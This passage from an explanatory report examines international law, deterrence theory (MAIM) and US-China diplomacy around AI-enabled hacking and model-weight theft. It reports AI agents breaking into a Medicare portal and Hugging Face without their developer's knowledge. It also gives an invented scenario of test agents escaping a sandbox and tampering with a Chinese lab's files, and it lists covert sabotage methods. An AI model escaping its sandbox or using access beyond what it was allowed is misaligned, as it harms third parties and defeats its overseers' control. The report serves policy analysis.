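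Australia's complaint was against a company. A complaint against the United States would need a different legal basis, because international law does not normally attribute a private company's acts to its home country.

In 2001, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main rules for when a company's act counts as the state's. It does if the company is using government powers that the law gives it, if the state instructed, directed or controlled the act, or if the state later adopts the act as its own. Control is hard to prove. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua but was not responsible for their abuses, because it had not controlled the operations in which they committed them.

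A state also answers for its officials when they exceed their orders. If an intelligence agency's AI agent attacked a target that nobody had chosen, the state would probably be responsible in the same way, although no international court has decided such a case.

Nothing suggests that the American government directed OpenAI's agent to the Medicare portal. Even if it had, the intrusion might not have broken international law, which does not forbid spying as such. Governments disagree about whether entering a computer in another country without damaging it violates that country's sovereignty. France says it can, while Britain does not accept that sovereignty creates a separate rule against such intrusions.

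A state can also be at fault for failing to stop harm that comes from its territory. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Many governments apply this principle to hacking, but Britain said in 2021 that it did not yet see a binding rule of this kind for cyberspace.

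The rule would not have helped Australia much, because it depends on what the state knew, and even OpenAI did not know about the breach until nearly two months after it happened. The United States would be in a weaker position if the same thing happened again, since it now knows that American companies' agents have entered foreign government systems. But most lawyers think the duty is to stop a known attack, not to supervise every company that might cause one.

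### What a wronged state may do

A government can always respond with acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats or refusing to buy a company's products. Countermeasures are acts that would normally break international law, such as suspending a treaty obligation or disabling the other state's servers. A government may take them only against a state that has broken the law, and only to make that state stop or repair the harm. They must be proportionate and not involve force. A government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state breaks the law itself, which is a reason for caution when AI agents attack through other people's servers.

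The United Nations Charter allows force in self-defence only against an armed attack. Many governments accept that a cyberattack could qualify if it killed people or destroyed property as a bomb would. Reading Medicare's program files falls far short of an armed attack.

Stealing a frontier model's weights would be far more serious, but it would still be copying. The law would depend on who did it:

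| Who takes the weights | Is a state responsible? | Main responses open to the victim's government |
|---|---|---|
| A state's hackers, or a group under its orders | Yes, if the intrusion broke international law | Sanctions and criminal charges; countermeasures if it considers the intrusion unlawful |
| A rival company acting for itself | Usually not, unless its government directed the theft or adopted it | Charges and sanctions against the company; a demand that its government act |
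| An AI agent that a private company was testing | Usually not | A demand that the company delete the copy; charges if its country's law allows them |

Even in the first case, the victim's government might struggle to name a binding rule that the thief's government had broken. The United States and China agreed in 2015 not to steal trade secrets online for commercial advantage, but this was a political promise, not a treaty. A state could also say that it took the weights for national security, a purpose the promise did not cover.

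Stealing an AI model would almost certainly not justify force on its own, however dangerous the model is. The closest precedent is probably the Soviet Union's theft of atomic bomb designs in the 1940s. Britain imprisoned the physicist Klaus Fuchs for passing them on, and neither Britain nor the United States treated the theft as an armed attack.

If someone then used the stolen model to shut down hospitals, that would be a separate act, and a government could judge it by the harm it caused. The government might not need to prove that a state was responsible before responding, because international law lets it plead necessity when breaking a rule is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. It could use this plea to justify disabling servers abroad where the model was running, as long as doing so did not seriously harm another country's essential interests.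 Governments disagree about how far the plea extends to cyberattacks.

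## Could such attacks set states against each other?

A government that feels threatened by a rival's AI could attack the companies building it, to slow their work rather than steal it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments will do this and that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and expect to survive the retaliation.

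### How the threat is supposed to work

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that had it alone might develop weapons its rivals could not withstand, perhaps even ones that made their nuclear arsenals useless. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Either outcome would be bad for its rivals, so they have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

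Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a state would make a decade of progress in a year, and a lead of a few months could become overwhelming.

The rivals also have the means to stop it. Frontier training needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide or protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that putting one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building it normally and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. The paper sets out an example of how attacks might escalate:

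| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, spying on its staff's devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly making a training run worse, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

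Hendrycks and colleagues want states to prepare more cyberattacks so that they don't have to use missiles. Hacking is cheaper. It can also be hard to notice, because training runs are unpredictable and the victim may blame a bug. They expect some of these attacks to cause "minimal diplomatic fallout".

States have less reason to bid for dominance if they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. This deterrent works only if states can see what their rivals are building and tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. Sabotage also has to remain possible, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest agreements not to fortify data centres, like the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Each side must also know what the other would attack, and how. Finally, dangerous AI has to stay in the hands of governments that respond rationally to threats. The standoff is meant to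 be temporary, with inspections gradually replacing some of the spying.

### Would it deter anyone?

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence stable. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, which they call the "salami slicing problem". They also doubt that China's threats would be credible, because American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Even a successful attack might only delay a project, since the victim could rebuild its data centre or train elsewhere.

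In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the nuclear comparison misleads critics, because sabotage would come before a rival succeeded, not in retaliation. They propose fully automated AI research as a red line, but add that a vague line can also work. For example, the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to shut down its power grid.

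A red line at fully automated AI research is clearer than one at "superintelligence", but companies will probably automate research gradually. A foreign spy agency would struggle to distinguish a company whose AI does 80% of the research from one whose AI does all of it.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states may misjudge each other's progress in AI. Satellites can detect data centres but not better training methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. A state might also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack because it mistakes this for a bid for dominance. If each side fears that the other is about to strike, both have a reason to strike first.

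Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race itself rather than MAIM. They are right that states would spy on each other and make mistakes without MAIM. However, a state that plans to attack in time depends far more on good intelligence than one that plans to survive a surprise. Some RAND researchers prefer planning to survive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the American AI industry resilient enough to discourage conflict. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

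The most damaging objection, made by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, is that a state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose in an attack. A state that thinks it has a 30% chance of escaping sabotage would certainly lose the programme by stopping but might keep it by carrying on, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

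Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can still steer a state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. They also think a state would hold back if it expected its rivals to keep escalating. That is plausible, but deterrence would then depend on threatening something worse than a ruined training run, which brings back the risk of war that cyberattacks were supposed to avoid.

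Wildeford and Delaney expect AI attacks to be hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja say this hardly matters, because a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. But they also say an attacker can use an early attack to warn the victim that it has crossed a line. The victim won't recognize the warning if the attack looks like a bug, so the attacker has to choose between staying hidden and making the warning understood.

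### What AI attackers change

Hacktron and Cathedral showed in 2026 that AI makes it easier to get into a developer's network, which supports the claim that AI projects are vulnerable. AI also makes sabotage an option for states with few skilled hackers.

AI helps less with covert sabotage, since there is no public evidence that an AI system can stay hidden for the weeks this may take. An agent that sets off an alarm could turn a secret operation into an open one, so that its government escalates without anyone having decided to.

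AI agents that search stolen code and messages could give each side a more accurate view of the other, or a misleading one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn about a check that did not exist, and an agent looking for signs of a secret project might make a similar mistake.

The biggest change is to deterrence. Threats work on leaders who know what their side is doing and can stop it. In July, OpenAI's management did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so no threat against the company or the American government could have stopped the attack. Open-weight models also give hacking abilities to people whom governments cannot easily find or threaten.

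AI attackers make sabotage easier but also make it harder to control who carries it out and when. This is bad for deterrence, which depends on states being able to attack but doing so only deliberately.

### If a rival can copy the leader

Theft affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) differently from sabotage. RAND has studied this race as a possible prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither rushed. Each country weighs the benefit of being first against the dangers of going too fast.

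An example with invented numbers shows how theft could change a country's choice about whether to rush. Suppose a country that rushes loses 4 points from the added danger, and the country that is first gains 10 points while the other loses 10. If both rush, neither gets ahead. Now suppose that each side can copy most of the other's lead, so that being first is worth only 3 points.

| Value of being first | What the rival does | Result of holding back | Result of rushing |
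|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Holds back | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | Rushes | −10 | −4 |
| 3 | Holds back | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Rushes | −3 | −4 |

Rushing is better in both cases when the lead is worth 10, but holding back is better when it is worth 3. Holding back becomes the better choice once the danger of rushing outweighs the value of the lead.

This calming effect depends on both sides being able to steal. The AI Frontiers article suggests that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. If only China can steal, an American lead is worth 3 but a Chinese lead is still worth 10. China would then gain from rushing whenever the United States held back, and American leaders would know this.

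The effect of a theft also depends on what is stolen. A rival that steals only weights may have to steal again to keep up, so a leader that slows down slows the rival too, but one that steals training methods might overtake a leader that pauses.

Theft can also make the leader rush. A company or government that expects to lose its lead in three months has a reason to use that lead immediately, for example by putting its best model to work on AI research before the safeguards are ready. The temptation is strongest if it believes a short lead could become permanent, as in an intelligence recursion.

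A state that can steal a rival's model has less reason to sabotage it, because the copy keeps it from falling far behind. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. By this logic, excellent security at American companies might alarm China, which would lose its easiest way of keeping up and might turn to sabotage.

That is a poor reason to leave weights unprotected. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to keep weights from terrorists and other dangerous groups. A company could do this while leaving weights exposed to superpowers only if its security stopped gangs but not superpowers, which is roughly what RAND's SL3 is meant to do. The gap in capability between gangs and superpowers is likely to shrink as criminals get better AI tools.

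### Who uses these arguments

The racing argument has the most influence in Washington. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Anthropic makes a narrower version of the argument, that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace.

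American officials and companies mostly treat copying as a reason to restrict China. Anthropic cites its accusations about distillation in calling for export controls, and the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November. The argument that a lead isn't worth rushing for if others can copy it has had much less influence on policy.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a technology as "a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Export controls make this suspicion easier to understand, because the government proposing shared limits is also trying to keep China behind.

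Neither government has publicly adopted mutual sabotage as a policy. Most proposals in Washington instead call for stronger protection for American laboratories and threats against anyone who attacks them. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar alternative, in which the United States hardens its projects, conceals their progress and promises massive retaliation. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements.

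Others want to stop the race altogether. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to a 22 November essay by Wang, the co-author of the sabotage paper, about the danger of losing control to AI.

### A scenario: the honest denial

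Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a conflict. The following scenario is invented but based heavily on the events of 2026.

In a hypothetical case, AI agents taking a hacking test at an American developer escape from their sandbox. Looking for test material, they enter the network of a leading Chinese laboratory, where they copy private code and change a settings file. The same evening, the laboratory's largest training run crashes. Large runs often crash, so this may be a coincidence.

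By Monday, Chinese investigators have found the name of one of the American company's servers in their records, and Beijing demands an explanation. The company asks its managers whether anyone ordered an attack. They say nobody did, so the company denies involvement in good faith. OpenAI, after all, took a week after the July attack ended to realise that its own agents were responsible.

On Tuesday, the American government truthfully says that it ordered nothing. This helps Beijing little, because a guilty government would say the same. Chinese analysts now have four possible explanations: American sabotage, theft by a competitor, a stray agent, or a third party that planted the server name to frame the company. The false denial makes a stray agent seem less likely, although an accident could easily lead to such a denial.

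The laboratory then has to decide whether to restart its training run from saved copies that the intruders may have altered. Some officials want to wait. Others think the Americans are trying to secure their lead and will attack again, and they propose disabling the servers that the attack came from.

If China does this on Thursday, American officials see a Chinese attack on one of their most important companies and know of no provocation. By the time the company finds its agents' records the following Monday, China has carried out a real attack that they feel they must answer.

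War would still be unlikely, because states have put up with serious hacking for decades. After the SolarWinds operation, the United States imposed sanctions on Russia and expelled ten diplomats, and Australia answered the Medicare breach with complaints and new rules. China could also disconnect the laboratory and wait, losing perhaps a week of training.

Leaders will find it harder to give up a week if they think the race is almost over. The idea of mutual sabotage could make the mistake more likely, because a government that expects sabotage will more readily take an accident for an attack. If the company had first said that it did not yet know and was checking its test records, Beijing would have had a reason to wait. The American government would also need a quick way to tell Beijing what the company found.

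### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments agreed in September 2026 to build one. Their earlier talks had gone badly. The Los Angeles Times reports that American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss AI that escapes human control, but the Chinese side treated this as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. That November, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks, but changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed both governments.

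At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that such talks would also show Washington how advanced Chinese AI was and where it was vulnerable (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Knowing more about each other's AI could prevent mistakes, but each side may say less if it thinks the other is there to spy.

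US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States in September. Bessent said before the summit that followed that the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48 (2026). Such an arrangement would cover the scenario above.

On 25 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a separate channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from both governments. Neither statement explains how the channel will work.

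The next two months brought more promises than details:

- On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned against "illusions" about their differences.
- A week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
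- On 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports.
- The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.
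- The two governments scheduled their next AI talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News.

The hardest practical choice is which incidents should trigger an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

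The Saturday break-in in the scenario would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's, because the agents only copied code and changed a file. Although a low threshold could produce many trivial alerts, a break-in at a frontier laboratory deserves an alert even if the damage is small, because the victim may suspect sabotage.

A government can warn another only about incidents it knows of. Triolo says both countries would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to their governments. The United States has no such federal law, and California's reporting rule would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Even with such a law, a warning could come too late if the company had not noticed what its agents were doing.

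Secrecy is another obstacle. To prove that an attack was an accident, the American government might have to show China the agents' records, which could reveal how the company tests its models and which software flaws they can exploit. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

The channel could still be useful before anyone solves these problems. An official who can quickly reach a known counterpart can at least ask for a few days to investigate. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks their wider relationship may not allow much more than the limited results of the September summit.

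### Other countries

A channel between two governments leaves out others whose companies or public services an agent might attack. Australia was in that position when it had to rely on OpenAI to tell it about the Medicare breach. Its planned reporting law would help it learn of incidents sooner, but Australia could find it hard to punish a company that does no business there.

The EU has its reporting code, and Britain has AISI. In 2024, the EU, Britain, the United States and seven other governments, including Australia's, formed a network of AI safety institutes to cooperate on testing. China is not a member, and the network was not designed to handle a crisis.

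In an American-Chinese dispute, a strike against a rival's training run could also hit a data centre in a country that has no part in the AI race, because developers rent computing power in many places. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country that has fallen behind, such as Russia with its weak AI industry, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models.
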